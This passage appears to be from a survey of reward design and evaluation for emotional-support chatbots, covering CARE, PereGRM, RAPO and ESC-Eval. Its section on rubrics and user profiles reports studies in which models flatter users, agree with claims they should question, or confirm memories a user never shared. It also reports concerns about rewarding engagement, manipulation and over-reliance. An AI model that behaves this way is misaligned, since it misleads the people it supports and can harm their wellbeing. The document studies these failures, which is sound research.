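reward = sum over the three kinds of empathy of (weight × average score on its criteria)

Suppose one reply scores 0.9 for cognitive empathy, 0.5 for affective and 0.3 for proactive, while another scores 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9.

1. With the weights from the break-up example, the insightful reply gets 0.40 × 0.9 + 0.35 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.61. The practical reply gets 0.60, so the two are practically tied.
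2. The seeker then asks what to do next, and the weights change to 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. The same scores now give the insightful reply 0.46 and the practical one 0.74.

A weight of 0.6 is more extreme than any in the table. With the weights for the leaking pipe, the practical reply would still score higher, 0.68 to 0.53.

The policy writes six replies to the same message, and the judge scores all six by the same rubric, so GRPO compares them fairly. The policy receives a reward at every turn. This reward replaces the original one in RLVER or MICA, so in the RLVER version the policy learns from the judge's score instead of the simulated seeker's emotion score.

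### How the generator learns what to reward

The generator starts by imitating 1,500 example rubrics. To produce them, the researchers took conversations from ESConv and another support dataset, MINT, and sorted the supporters' strategies into the three kinds of empathy:

| Kind of empathy | ESConv strategies | Share of ESConv messages |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | Question, restatement or paraphrasing, others | 44.9% |
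| Affective | Affirmation and reassurance, self-disclosure, reflection of feelings | 33.3% |
| Proactive | Providing suggestions, information | 21.7% |

The researchers gave a language model the conversation, the supporter's actual reply and these labels, and it wrote a rubric for that turn. Two other models checked each rubric for clarity, repetition and fit with the turn. The researchers kept a rubric only if both models approved it and their overall scores for the original reply were within 0.2 points of each other.

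After this stage, the generator gave cognitive empathy the highest weight at almost every turn, whatever the seeker's emotion. This may be partly because the mapping labels ESConv's large "others" category, which includes pleasantries, as cognitive.

The second stage uses 2,800 pairs of replies. The researchers collected conversations between people and chatbots, stopped each one partway and had GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2 write the next reply. Three annotators judged each pair, and the majority decided which reply was better. The generator then writes a rubric without seeing either reply, and earns more if the rubric favours the one people preferred:

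preference reward = sum of weight × average of tanh[(preferred reply's score − rejected reply's score) / 0.7]

The tanh function keeps each criterion's contribution between −1 and 1. On a five-point scale, a one-point lead contributes 0.89 and a two-point lead contributes 0.99. A rubric therefore scores higher when several criteria slightly favour the preferred reply than when one favours it by a wide margin.

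A smaller reward, worth at most 0.1, depends on the order of the weights. If the preferred reply contains two affective strategies, one cognitive strategy and no proactive ones, then affective empathy should have the highest weight, and proactive empathy should not outweigh either of the others. Each violation removes half of this reward. The generator also receives 0.3 for producing the right format.

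This second stage changed the rubrics substantially. Affective empathy now had the highest average weight early in conversations, and cognitive empathy overtook it around the eighth turn. Affective empathy also counted for more when the seeker's emotion was negative. The early emphasis on feelings agrees with Feeney and Collins, but not with Liu and colleagues, who put exploration before comforting. Proactive empathy remained a minor part of the rubrics on average, so the generator did not learn to shift generally towards practical help late in conversations. The policy's training conversations lasted only eight turns, so it would have had little practice with the later, more cognitive rubrics.

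### Which parts of CARE matter

To find out what the adaptation contributes, Huang and colleagues trained versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with parts of the method missing. They tested them on SentientBench, the set of simulated conversations also used to test RLVER, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the judge:

| Reward used in training | Score | Successes | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward model | 22.9 | 1.3% | 65.0% |
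| Generator trained only on example rubrics | 28.2 | 10.7% | 62.0% |
| Adaptive weights, fixed criteria | 41.6 | 1.3% | 41.3% |
| Adaptive criteria, equal weights | 64.2 | 34.3% | 24.0% |
| Full CARE | 91.4 | 72.3% | 2.0% |

Rewriting the criteria appears to matter more than changing the weights. Keeping the criteria fixed lowered performance by almost 50 points, while making the weights equal lowered it by 27. The 27-point drop is surprisingly large, since the published weights stay fairly close to a third. In the leaking-pipe example, the adaptive weights give the chatbot's reply 3.25 out of 5, and equal weights would give it 3.17. But GRPO magnifies small differences within a group, and slight changes in which replies rank highest could add up over many updates.

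The generator trained only on example rubrics adapts both the weights and the criteria, but did worse than the version with fixed criteria. Adaptation alone is therefore not enough, and most of the benefit depends on the human preferences used in the second stage.

Comparing the top and bottom rows of the table exaggerates CARE's advantage over scalar rewards. The scalar row uses MICA's reward model in CARE's training setup, whereas the researchers' reproduction of the complete MICA method scored 79.0, so CARE's gain over a strong existing system is 12 points. This gain is more convincing than RLVER's in one respect, because CARE's policy was not trained on the emotion score that SentientBench measures.

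### How well CARE matches human preferences

The generator's rubrics are only moderately good at picking the reply people prefer. On 166 pairs kept out of training, the preferred reply scored higher in 59.4% of cases, tied in 11.5% and scored lower in 29.1%. With an untrained generator, the preferred reply scored higher in 49.3% of cases, so the two stages of training added only about 17 correct pairs. Leaving out the check on the order of the weights lowered the trained generator's figure from 59.4% to 56.4%, a difference of about five pairs that could easily be chance.

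Some of these pairs may have no clear winner. In one published training pair, a seeker says they would rather buy a game online than go to a shop. Both replies agree that this is convenient and ask what kind of game the seeker wants. Huang and colleagues don't report how often their annotators agreed, so it is unclear how close 59.4% is to the best possible result. Even so, when a rubric ranks the wrong reply first in nearly three out of ten pairs, the policy will sometimes learn from the wrong example.

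Human judges preferred CARE, the policy trained with these rubrics, to MICA and RLVER. Fifteen annotators with backgrounds in psychology each read 30 conversations from a pool of 50 and chose between the three systems' replies without knowing which system wrote each one. Excluding 15 ties, they chose CARE 224 times (51.5%), RLVER 107 times (24.6%) and MICA 104 times (23.9%). If there were no real difference between the systems, each would have been chosen about a third of the time.

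This comparison is the best evidence for CARE, but it covers only one reply per conversation. It therefore can't test CARE's central claim, that support improves as the seeker's needs change. The conversations also came from the same collection as the generator's preference data, and no version of CARE with fixed criteria or equal weights was included, so part of CARE's lead could come from a better judge or from training on human preferences in any form. Annotators chose MICA and RLVER about equally often, although MICA had scored 32 points higher on SentientBench, so a large lead in simulation may make little difference to human readers.

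### Adapting to the individual

CARE's generator sees only the current conversation. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Empathy to Personalized Empathy*, also give the judge information about the user from earlier conversations. Their dataset, PersonaEmp, starts from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with chatbots, and covers 2,780 users. For each user it contains:

- memories, such as past events and preferences, taken from the conversations
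- a persona, which a language model infers from the memories
- about two new messages asking for support or social advice, which a language model writes to fit that user

One user is shy, has a small group of close friends and prefers reading to sport. In one message written for this user, two of the friends want to do something active at the weekend, and the user worries about slowing them down. Telling this user to go along and enjoy it would miss what makes them anxious, though it might be a good reply to an outgoing person.

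The reward method, PereGRM, extends PERM. For understanding, expression and reception, the judge first writes criteria suited to the user and message, then analyses the reply and scores it from 1 to 5. The rest works as in PERM. PereGRM's judge writes new criteria each time it scores a reply, so two replies to the same message may be judged by different standards, whereas in CARE all replies in a group share one rubric. In one version, Zheng and colleagues reduce this noise by repeating the process eight times and averaging the scores, which takes 24 judge calls per reply instead of three.

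They trained Qwen3-8B and tested it in two ways. One test used a random tenth of the users, and the other used a group whose personality profiles had been left out of training. The table shows average scores from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which was not the judge in training:

| Training | Random users | Unseen personalities |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.86 | 2.82 |
| PERM (no user information in the reward) | 3.11 | 3.22 |
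| RLPA (an earlier method for personalising chatbots) | 3.43 | 3.28 |
| PereGRM | 3.50 | 3.32 |
| PereGRM, averaging eight scores | 3.58 | 3.38 |

PereGRM did best in both tests, but personalisation contributed much less for unfamiliar kinds of people than for the random users. For unfamiliar kinds of people, PERM, which uses no information about the user, gained 0.40 points over the untrained model, compared with PereGRM's 0.50. For the random users, the gains were 0.25 and 0.64. The test also scored replies by criteria written for each user, which probably favours a policy trained on such criteria.

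A further experiment varied the memories given to the trained policy and scored its responses with the judge used in training. The policy scored 4.34 with the right memories, 4.20 with none, and 3.47 with another user's. Its responses clearly depend on the memories, but wrong memories lowered the score far more than correct ones raised it. That is a concern for any real service, because the dataset has only about four memories per user, and the persona is a language model's guess from them. Three annotators checked 30 examples and accepted 94% of the personas as reasonably supported, but a persona can be consistent with four memories and still be wrong about the person.

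The scores are hard to verify. When three trained annotators rated 30 replies, their ratings had an average correlation with each other of only 0.12. The two LLM judges' scores correlated more strongly with the human ratings, at 0.38 and 0.49. Zheng and colleagues take this as support for using LLM judges, but annotators who agree so little hardly provide a standard for comparison. The experiments also cover only single replies, and no actual users rated them.

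### When people want something that doesn't help

Adapting rewards to a person's preferences assumes that people prefer what is good for them. Zaki argues that caring for someone can mean making them feel worse for a while, or going against their wishes. In exposure therapy, one of the most effective treatments for phobias, a therapist has the patient face what they fear. Therapists who try to spare patients distress, for instance by ending the exercise early, may make the treatment less effective.

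Zaki separates three things that most research on empathy treats as one: how the supporter wants the person to feel, how the person wants to feel, and what helps the person. Comforting someone is simple when all three match. But a child with chronic pain and their parents may all want the child to avoid discomfort, and keeping the child out of school does this but makes the child more anxious and depressed in the long run. The child and parents are satisfied with the support, so a satisfaction rating would not reveal the harm.

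None of the signals in CARE or PereGRM measures the long-term result. CARE's preference labels come from annotators who read a conversation and chose a reply, so they don't record what the seeker wanted either. PereGRM's judge has to predict the user's reaction, and when judging reception it must consider whether the reply would make this user "genuinely eager to continue the conversation". Such eagerness may be a reasonable sign that the user feels understood, but rewarding it has the same weakness as rewarding long sessions, since a good reply sometimes leads the user to end the conversation and call a friend.

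Knowing the user makes this problem worse. Williams and colleagues' policy had to infer from a few hints which users would approve of harmful encouragement. A chatbot with a persona and memories starts with much of the information needed to identify them.

### Rubrics and profiles that encourage agreement

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, tested whether well-meant criteria can teach a model to agree when it shouldn't. Without mentioning agreement, they asked a language model to write rubrics for values such as supportiveness and empathy. The supportiveness rubric rewarded replies that "validate their views" and penalised those that "challenge the user's position". The social harmony rubric rewarded avoiding awkward corrections even when the user had the facts wrong.

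The researchers chose 20 values that seemed likely to cause this problem. For each one, they used GRPO to train one copy of a small Llama model on a rubric that emphasised the value and another on a rubric that emphasised its opposite. They measured how often each model went along with a claim it should have questioned. After 1,000 training steps, the rate averaged 39.9% with the value emphasised and 36.9% with its opposite. The gap had grown steadily from 0.3 percentage points at step 10 and was largest for supportiveness, at 6 points.

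All 20 pairs differed in the same direction, but the effect is small. A neutral rubric produced 37.9%, only two points below the average for the emphasised values. For 20 randomly chosen values, some gaps went the other way. The experiment therefore shows that particular wordings can encourage agreement, but not that every rubric for empathy does. None of CARE's tests measures this effect directly. CARE scored higher than MICA overall on EQ-Bench3 but lower for warmth under all three judges, which is reassuring because it means CARE did not win simply by being warmer.

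Information about the user had a larger effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a one-paragraph profile of the user just before a message that invited agreement. Inappropriate agreement rose in every model, by an average of 7 percentage points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Someone else's profile made little difference. Even without a profile, the models agreed inappropriately with 34% of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement, compared with 14% from users who seemed open to it. The users were synthetic, so the figures don't show how often this happens in practice.

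Stored memories also create a risk that a chatbot will confirm things that are not in its memory. *OP-Bench* (2026), a test for chatbots that remember their users, checks for this. In emotional support, a chatbot might agree that a user had often mentioned how cruel their sister was, when the user never had.

### Keeping support from becoming flattery

Much of the difficulty comes from the word "validate", which can apply to a feeling or to a claim. Someone who writes that their partner never cared about them may need the chatbot to acknowledge their hurt, but the chatbot cannot know whether the claim is true. CARE's rubrics sometimes make this distinction. For the parent who blamed themselves, the reply earned top marks for affective empathy while challenging the self-blame. In another example, a manager complains about a team member who resists a new process, and the rubric rewards the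 reply for also understanding the team member's side. But the generator's reward does not require such a criterion, so a rubric includes one only when the generator happens to write it.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues' grader makes this check explicit. It first labels each claim in the user's message, for example as valid, contested or impossible to verify, and then judges whether the reply should have questioned it. Its verdicts matched the majority of human labels 92% of the time. A developer could run a similar check alongside an adaptive rubric and withhold the reward when a reply agrees with a claim it should have questioned. This would work less well for private conflicts, where the grader has only the user's account.

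They also recommend auditing preference data by type of claim, because an average can hide a problem. In data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between chatbots' replies, voters favored the more agreeable reply by only 9 points overall, but by 23 points when the user had made an invalid claim about morals or relationships. In a dataset designed to collect diverse values from annotators in five countries, the margin for the same kind of claim was −2 points. The people who supply the preferences, and the instructions they follow, therefore affect how much flattery a reward model can learn.

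A third safeguard is to leave out the user's profile, or summarise it differently, when the user may need correcting. In emotional support, this may also remove useful information, such as that the user is grieving or hates being given advice. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, want personalisation to do more than mirror the user. They point out that much of the value of therapy comes from hearing other perspectives. A profile could help the chatbot offer these, for example by phrasing a disagreement in a way the user will listen to. Huang and colleagues warn that an adaptive reward can also make a chatbot more persuasive, and recommend monitoring for manipulation and over-reliance.

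Rewarding what people need instead of what they want is risky because someone has to decide what they need. Zaki describes readers who felt empathy for the writer of a weak essay and gave it inflated praise. People who discover they were told this kind of well-meant lie feel worse and judge the person who told it as immoral. A chatbot that overrides a seeker's wishes based on four memories could easily be just as wrong. This is a good reason to keep criteria such as the one in CARE's example about the old friend, under which a reply scores higher if it leaves the decision to the seeker.

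## Feedback in words

The rubrics in CARE and PereGRM are written in words, but the policy receives only the number that the judge computes from them. A written critique could identify which part of a reply went wrong and what the seeker needed instead. However, training changes token probabilities, and a sentence such as "You gave advice too early" doesn't specify which probabilities to change or by how much.

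### Learning from a teacher's comments

One early solution was to train a chatbot to predict its teacher's comments. *Dialogue Learning with Human-in-the-Loop* (Li, Miller and colleagues, 2016) tried this with questions about films. A small chatbot first learned from 1,000 questions with known answers. It then answered 10,000 more, and crowdworkers commented on each answer in their own words. For example, when the chatbot was asked who wrote *Coraline* and answered with a genre, a crowdworker pointed out the mistake and suggested Henry Selick or Neil Gaiman.

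To predict whether a comment will be praise or a correction, the model has to work out which answers are right, and this also improves its own answers. The researchers compared this method with one that simply copies rewarded answers, and varied the share of the 10,000 answers for which rewards were available. The table shows accuracy on new questions:

| Training signal | No rewards | Rewards for 10% | Rewards for 50% | Rewards for all |
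|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards only | 33.3% | 34.0% | 36.5% | 37.5% |
| Comments only | 35.8% | 35.8% | 35.8% | 35.8% |
| Both | 43.1% | 43.8% | 44.3% | 44.1% |

Comments were more useful than rewards when rewards were rare, and slightly less useful when rewards were common. Combining the two worked best throughout, even without new rewards, because the combined method could still copy the answers to the first 1,000 questions.

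Comments on comforting replies would probably help less, because they can't supply a right answer. The method also had trouble when most comments were praise. In a simpler simulated task, the chatbot became so accurate that it received hardly any corrections. It then learned to predict the same comment every time, and its accuracy fell from 100% to 30% in one round. Giving praise and corrections equal weight in training prevented this. Comments from seekers might need the same balancing, since their ratings in ESConv are mostly high.

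### Turning a critique into new probabilities

Today's language models can read a critique and revise their work, so a developer can train on the revision. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) trains a model to make its first answers resemble the ones it gives after feedback. *MulFeRL* (2026) also uses feedback to generate new answers.

Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) introduced a method that doesn't need the second answer in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*. Self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO) uses the same model as both student and teacher. The student answers without feedback. The teacher, which has the feedback in its prompt, calculates how likely it would have been to write each token of the student's answer. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's, a process called distillation.

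In one example, the task is to write a program that returns all the numbers from 1 to n, and the feedback on the student's answer is "Don't include n." With this feedback in its prompt, the model gives a much lower probability to the part of the program that includes n, while most of the other tokens hardly change. Unlike in GRPO, each token gets its own advantage:

advantage = log (probability with the feedback / probability without it)

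A token that becomes half as likely gets −0.69, and one that becomes twice as likely gets 0.69.

On a set of programming problems, Qwen3-8B reached 48.8% accuracy with SDPO and 41.2% with GRPO. Some of this gain came from the content of the feedback, not only from identifying the faulty tokens. When Hübotter and colleagues averaged the advantages into one number per answer, SDPO lost some accuracy but still beat GRPO. However, SDPO depends on how well the model can use feedback, and a model with 1.5 billion parameters did worse with it than with GRPO.

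They also varied what the teacher could see:

| Added to the teacher's prompt | Student's accuracy after training |
|---|---|
| Results of running the program, such as error messages | 39.9% |
| A correct solution that the student had found in another attempt | 42.6% |
| Both | 48.3% |
| Both, plus the student's original attempt | 44.5% |

Seeing the original attempt made the teacher too inclined to repeat it.

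Even factual feedback doesn't always help. *Surprisal-Guided Selection* (2026) tested self-distillation on writing fast code. The version with error messages and running times scored 26.3%, while the version without them scored 30.4%. The paper suggests that the feedback added nothing new because the task already had detailed numerical rewards. If so, written feedback should be more useful in emotional support, where the scores are coarse. But critiques of comforting replies are opinions, unlike error messages, which record what happened when the program ran.

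### How RAPO uses a seeker's reaction

Ye and colleagues adapted self-distillation to emotional support in reaction-aware policy optimization (RAPO). The method works as follows:

1. GPT-4o selects turns from ESConv that are worth training on, which reduces about 13,000 turns to 5,412.
2. The policy writes four replies to the seeker's latest message.
3. ESC-Role, a language model trained to play people in distress, writes the seeker's reaction to each reply.
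4. DeepSeek-R1 reads all four replies and reactions together. It acts as a generative reward model, which means that it writes an assessment as well as a score. It criticises each reply, ranks the four and gives each a different score between 0 and 1.
5. GRPO trains the policy on the scores.
6. The policy also learns from the critique of the lowest-scoring reply through self-distillation.

The first step is meant to find turns that changed the seeker's mood, but the published prompt uses a simpler test. It checks whether the supporter's reply shows a useful skill, such as validating a feeling or asking a clarifying question. It filters out greetings and empty acknowledgements but doesn't check the seeker's mood.

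Consider again the seeker whose partner of six years has just moved out. The replies, reactions and scores here are made up:

| Reply | Simulated reaction | Score | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks what the last few days have been like | Describes the empty flat and the sleepless nights | 0.8 | 1.34 |
| Remarks that this must be painful | Thanks the chatbot and adds nothing | 0.6 | 0.45 |
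| Recommends joining a sports club | Answers that getting out of bed is hard enough | 0.4 | −0.45 |
| "I'm so sorry. Everybody goes through break-ups." | Apologises for making a fuss | 0.2 | −1.34 |

DeepSeek-R1 might criticise the last reply for treating the end of a six-year relationship as routine, which made the seeker ashamed of grieving. The policy then recalculates the probability of each word in the reply, with the critique and the seeker's reaction in its prompt. The probability of "I'm so sorry" barely changes. For the next word, the probability of "Everybody" falls from 30% to 3%, while that of "Six", which could begin "Six years is a long time", rises from 5% to 40%.

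Self-distillation trains the policy to make the same changes without seeing the critique. GRPO alone would have made "I'm so sorry" less likely too, without indicating what to write instead of "Everybody".

The combined objective, which training tries to increase, is

J = J(GRPO) − η × L

L = sum over every position in the worst reply, and every possible token there, of π × log(π / q)

Here π is a token's probability without the critique, and q is its probability with the critique. L is zero when the two sets of probabilities match. To save memory, RAPO calculates L using only 256 individual tokens at each position and treats the rest as one group. The teacher is a running average of the policy's recent versions. Averaging matters because Hübotter and colleagues found that training eventually broke down when the teacher was always the latest version.

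The setting η controls how much the critique counts, and Ye and colleagues set it to 0.001. They also write the combined effect on a token as

advantage = GRPO advantage + η × log(q / π)

For "Everybody", this gives −1.34 + 0.001 × (−2.30) = −1.342, so the critique would hardly matter. It seems to have a larger role in their main equations, which average the GRPO part over the replies and their tokens but sum the distillation part. For a 75-token reply in a group of four, that would multiply the critique's relative weight by 300 and change its contribution from −0.002 to about −0.7.

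### What RAPO achieved on EmoHarbor

The main test was *EmoHarbor* (Ye, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), from the same research group. It uses 100 simulated seekers with detailed profiles, which language models wrote by expanding real people's questionnaire answers. Each seeker has one part that tracks private thoughts, feelings and goals, and another that writes the messages. A third part rates the finished conversation as the seeker would, from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, including empathy, problem resolution, mood improvement and safety. The seeker can also end the conversation before the 15-turn limit.

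In RAPO's evaluation, GPT-4o played the seekers and gave the ratings. CPO, the closest competing method, also has a judge compare the whole group of replies, but using a rubric and no simulated reactions.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.10 | 2.59 | 2.99 |
| GRPO with a rubric | 2.02 | 2.58 | 2.59 |
| CPO | 2.15 | 2.58 | 3.03 |
| RAPO | 2.27 | 2.67 | 3.04 |

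Ye and colleagues report that RAPO improved on GRPO by 12.4%, or 0.25 points, for Qwen2.5-7B. But GRPO had made the model slightly worse, and RAPO's gain over the untrained model was only 0.17 points, compared with 0.08 and 0.05 for the other two models. GPT-5, with no training for this task, scored 3.83.

Almost half of Qwen2.5-7B's gain came from two of the ten qualities, human-likeness and safety. Mood improvement, the quality closest to the purpose of emotional support, rose only from 1.21 to 1.26 on a scale that starts at 1.

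To find out what the written feedback contributed, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B with parts of RAPO missing. The last column averages the other eight qualities:

| Version | Overall | Human-likeness | Safety | Other eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full RAPO | 2.27 | 2.90 | 4.42 | 1.93 |
| Without written feedback | 2.22 | 2.61 | 4.02 | 1.95 |
| Without simulated reactions | 2.18 | 2.46 | 4.01 | 1.92 |
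| Without either | 2.15 | 2.47 | 4.08 | 1.87 |

Written feedback added only 0.05 points overall, and all of the gain came from human-likeness and safety. On the other eight qualities, the version without it scored slightly higher on average. This is hard to reconcile with the argument for written feedback, that it should help the policy choose the right kind of support.

These differences are also small compared with the effect of changing the judge. When Qwen3-235B was the judge in the original EmoHarbor study, the chatbot Doubao-Pro scored 2.81 and SoulChat2.0 scored 1.73. With GPT-4o as the judge, SoulChat2.0 scored higher, at 2.29 to Doubao-Pro's 2.12.

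The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the critique either. The published prompt gives the teacher the original reply, the reaction, the critique and the best reply in the group, so some of the gain could come from that best reply. Including the original reply could also make the method less effective, as including the original attempt did in Hübotter and colleagues' programming tests.

Human ratings provide modest evidence that the written feedback helped. Three master's students compared replies from full RAPO and a version without written feedback in 50 simulated conversations, without knowing which version wrote each reply. By majority vote, they preferred full RAPO in 20 conversations and the other version in 11, with 19 ties. If the two versions were equally good, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 15% of the time.

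Two other benchmarks add little evidence that written feedback helps. On ESC-Eval, Qwen2.5-7B's overall score rose from 1.27 to 2.00 with RAPO, but it also reached 1.98 with GRPO and 1.99 with CPO. ESC-Role also simulated the seekers in both the training and this test. On SOTOPIA, which simulates social situations such as negotiations, written feedback raised the score from 3.70 to 3.87 when the model talked to a copy of itself, but only from 3.77 to 3.80 when it talked to GPT-4o.

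RAPO took about 13 hours to train on emotional support, compared with 9 for CPO. RAPO uses the extra time to simulate reactions and run self-distillation.

### Does the critique explain the failure?

RAPO's four replies all answer the same message, so any difference between the simulated reactions must come from the replies or from chance. Comparing them is more informative than guessing what went wrong in a single conversation. But the replies differ in several ways. In the break-up example, the worst reply is dismissive and also fails to ask a question, so DeepSeek-R1 could produce a convincing explanation based on either fault.

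One could test a critique directly by correcting only the fault it names and running the simulator again several times. If the critique is right, the seeker should react better than when the policy corrects something else. Ye and colleagues did not report such a test. They argue that comparing four replies offsets the noise in any single reaction. The comparison should make the ranking more reliable, but it doesn't show that the stated reasons are correct.

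The prompt also tells DeepSeek-R1 to list the weaknesses of every reply and not to give equal scores, so even if all four replies are good, it will criticize each one and score one lowest. The prompt includes scoring criteria and penalties for faults such as generic empathy and excessive length. Ye and colleagues present RAPO as an alternative to rubrics written by experts, but DeepSeek-R1 could base a critique on these criteria alone, regardless of how the simulated seeker reacted.

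There is some evidence that simulated inner reactions contain useful information. For the EmoHarbor study, 50 people talked to chatbots about problems of their own and rated the conversations. Ye and colleagues then had Qwen3-235B rate the same 183 conversations and measured how well its ratings correlated with the participants':

| What the judge saw | Problem resolution | Adapting the strategy | Safety |
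|---|---|---|---|
| The conversation | 0.35 | 0.22 | 0.43 |
| Plus the participant's profile | 0.49 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| Plus simulated thoughts and feelings | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The simulated thoughts helped the judge predict how real people rated the support they had received, but a correlation of 0.57 leaves about two thirds of the variation in those ratings unexplained. Predicting a rating is also easier than identifying its cause. RAPO's critic has less information, because it receives only the message that the simulated seeker sends, which may be mere politeness.

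### Written feedback for human counsellors

Experiments on human trainees can test more directly whether written feedback improves support, and how much reactions can teach without it.

*Multi-dimensional Assessment and Explainable Feedback for Counselor Responses to Client Resistance* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies how counsellors respond when a client pushes back. In one example, a client blames their mother for how they feel, and the counsellor answers, "Maybe it's just her way." According to the expert explanation, this reply defends the mother and so puts the counsellor on the opposite side from the client.

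The researchers collected 3,836 such exchanges from real text-based counselling. Experienced counsellors rated each reply on four qualities and explained their ratings:

- respect for the client's autonomy
- taking the client's side
- recognising deeper emotions
- moving the conversation forward

An eight-billion-parameter model then learned to produce both the ratings and the explanations. It scored between 77 and 81 on the four qualities, on a scale from 0 to 100 that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms. A version trained only on the ratings scored between 70 and 73. Training on the explanations therefore seems to have improved the model's ratings, although the two versions also used different learning rates.

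Li and colleagues tested the feedback on 43 novice counsellors. Each wrote replies to ten resistant clients and later revised them. The 22 who received the model's ratings and explanations improved more on all four qualities than the 21 who received nothing. But the same model scored the revisions, so participants could do well by following its advice even if the advice was poor. They also revised their old replies instead of answering new clients, so the study can't show that they learned anything lasting. Several participants wanted examples of better replies as well as explanations.

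Louie, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?*, ran a stronger test. They had 94 novices talk to one simulated client before the training, another during it and a third afterwards. The researchers randomly chose who would receive written feedback during the 20 minutes of practice. A language model trained on supervisors' comments marked the strengths and weaknesses of each message, explained them and suggested an alternative. The table shows how the share of messages with each feature changed, in percentage points:

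| Feature of the messages | Practice alone | Practice with feedback | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong empathy | −9.6 | +5.4 | 15.0 |
| Good reflections | +1.4 | +3.7 | 2.3 |
| Good questions | +2.4 | +6.6 | 4.1 |
| Poor suggestions | −5.9 | −5.5 | 0.4 |

Only the difference in empathy was statistically significant, but it was large, at 0.72 standard deviations. It arose mainly because empathy declined among those who practised alone.

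Louie and colleagues attribute this to the simulated clients, which resisted advice but didn't respond differently to empathy. Both groups therefore learned from the clients' reactions to give bad advice less often, but the novices without feedback had no reason to keep showing empathy. Training a chatbot on simulated reactions has the same weakness, because it can learn from them only about qualities that the simulator responds to. The criteria in RAPO's prompt might make up for this if they cover qualities that the simulator doesn't respond to.

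The last client was also less open about their feelings than the earlier ones, which may have contributed to the decline in empathy. The programs that scored the messages were trained mostly on the same supervisors' comments as the feedback model, so they may give higher scores to novices who adopted that model's style. The study measured skills only minutes after practice.

It is unclear whether the explanations or the suggested alternatives helped more. Novices who saw more alternatives with strong empathy showed more empathy afterwards, but examples of good questions and reflections had no clear effect on those skills.

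Participants did not accept all the feedback. One rejected a comment about assuming the client's feelings, because the client had stated them outright. Another noticed that the feedback discouraged an open question and then recommended one. A participant with experience of substance abuse objected that the feedback kept urging empathy for a client when the counsellor should have been worried about the client's children. RAPO gives its policy less opportunity to reject feedback, because the prompt tells the teacher to address the issues in the critique.

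## How trained agents are assessed

A developer who has trained a support chatbot needs to know whether it helps people more than it did before. The quickest tests take seconds and compare its replies with ones people wrote. The most informative tests follow distressed people for weeks and compare them with others who didn't have the chatbot. Research on training methods relies mainly on quicker tests.

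### Comparing a reply with a reference

The oldest tests take a conversation from a dataset such as ESConv, stop it just before one of the supporter's messages and have the chatbot write that message. A program then measures how closely the result resembles what the human supporter wrote, known as the reference reply. BLEU-2, for example, looks for shared words and shared pairs of neighbouring words. For a reply at least as long as the reference, the formula is

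BLEU-2 = √(share of the reply's words found in the reference × share of its word pairs found there)

Suppose a seeker's partner of six years has just moved out, and the human supporter wrote, "That must have been hard. How are you coping now?" Two possible replies would score as follows:

| Reply | Shared words | Shared pairs | BLEU-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Six years is a long time. What have the last few days been like?" | 2 of 14 | 0 of 13 | 0 |
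| "That must have been hard, but you are coping badly." | 8 of 10 | 4 of 9 | 0.60 |

The considerate reply gets nothing because it uses different words, and the insulting one does well because it copies the first sentence.

BERTScore is more flexible. It represents each word as a list of numbers that reflects its meaning in context, finds the most similar word in the other text, and averages the similarities. "Painful" can therefore match "hard". But the score still measures only resemblance, so "You should call him" and "You shouldn't call him" are rated as similar. A reply that takes a different but equally good approach scores lower, which is why *ESC-Judge* (2025) rejects tests that assume a single correct reply.

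Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *ESC-Eval*, compared such measures with human ratings. People played seekers based on 20 ESConv conversations, talked to five chatbots and rated them. The table shows how each measure correlated with their overall ratings:

| Measure | Correlation |
|---|---|
| BLEU-1 (shared single words) | −0.56 |
| ROUGE-L (longest series of words in the same order) | −0.43 |
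| METEOR (also matches synonyms and word forms) | 0.07 |

On the first two measures, the replies that looked most like the references tended to get the lowest ratings. Length may explain much of this. General-purpose models write long replies, which share a smaller proportion of their words with ESConv's short messages, and people may have preferred the fuller answers. With only five chatbots, the exact figures mean little, but the results do not suggest that word overlap is a sign of good support.

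The references are also weak, so a chatbot could get a perfect word-overlap score by reproducing poor replies. *HEART* (2026) compared the original supporters' replies in conversations from ESConv, which serve as the references, with new replies from 16 language models and 12 people. LLM judges preferred the originals in only 11.2% of comparisons, the lowest share of any entry. The best of the 12 people won 53.0%.

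ESConv is still in use, however. *ESC-Skills* (2026) uses 195 of its conversations to test how closely the strategies and replies of models as recent as GPT-5.4 match those of human supporters. It also includes a test with simulated seekers.

### Rating whole conversations: ESC-Eval

A reference reply also fixes the conversation up to that point, so the chatbot never has to live with the consequences of its own earlier messages. ESC-Eval removes this limitation by having each chatbot talk to a simulated seeker:

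1. GPT-4 extracted descriptions of people and their problems from seven datasets. After filtering by GPT-4 and by people, 2,801 of these role cards remained.
2. Zhao and colleagues trained a language model, ESC-Role, to play the person on a card. Human evaluators found its conversations hard to tell from the human ones in the source data.
3. ESC-Role talked to 14 chatbots, using 655 of the best cards.
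4. Fourteen annotators, two of them with a background in psychology or mental health, rated the conversations on seven qualities: fluency, varied expression, empathy, useful information, skill in giving support, human-likeness and overall preference.

The criteria are short descriptions of each score. In the version that Wang and colleagues used to test PEER, a conversation scores 0 for diversity if both its form and content have serious defects, 1 if only one is defective, 2 if neither has an obvious problem, and 3 if both are exceptionally varied.

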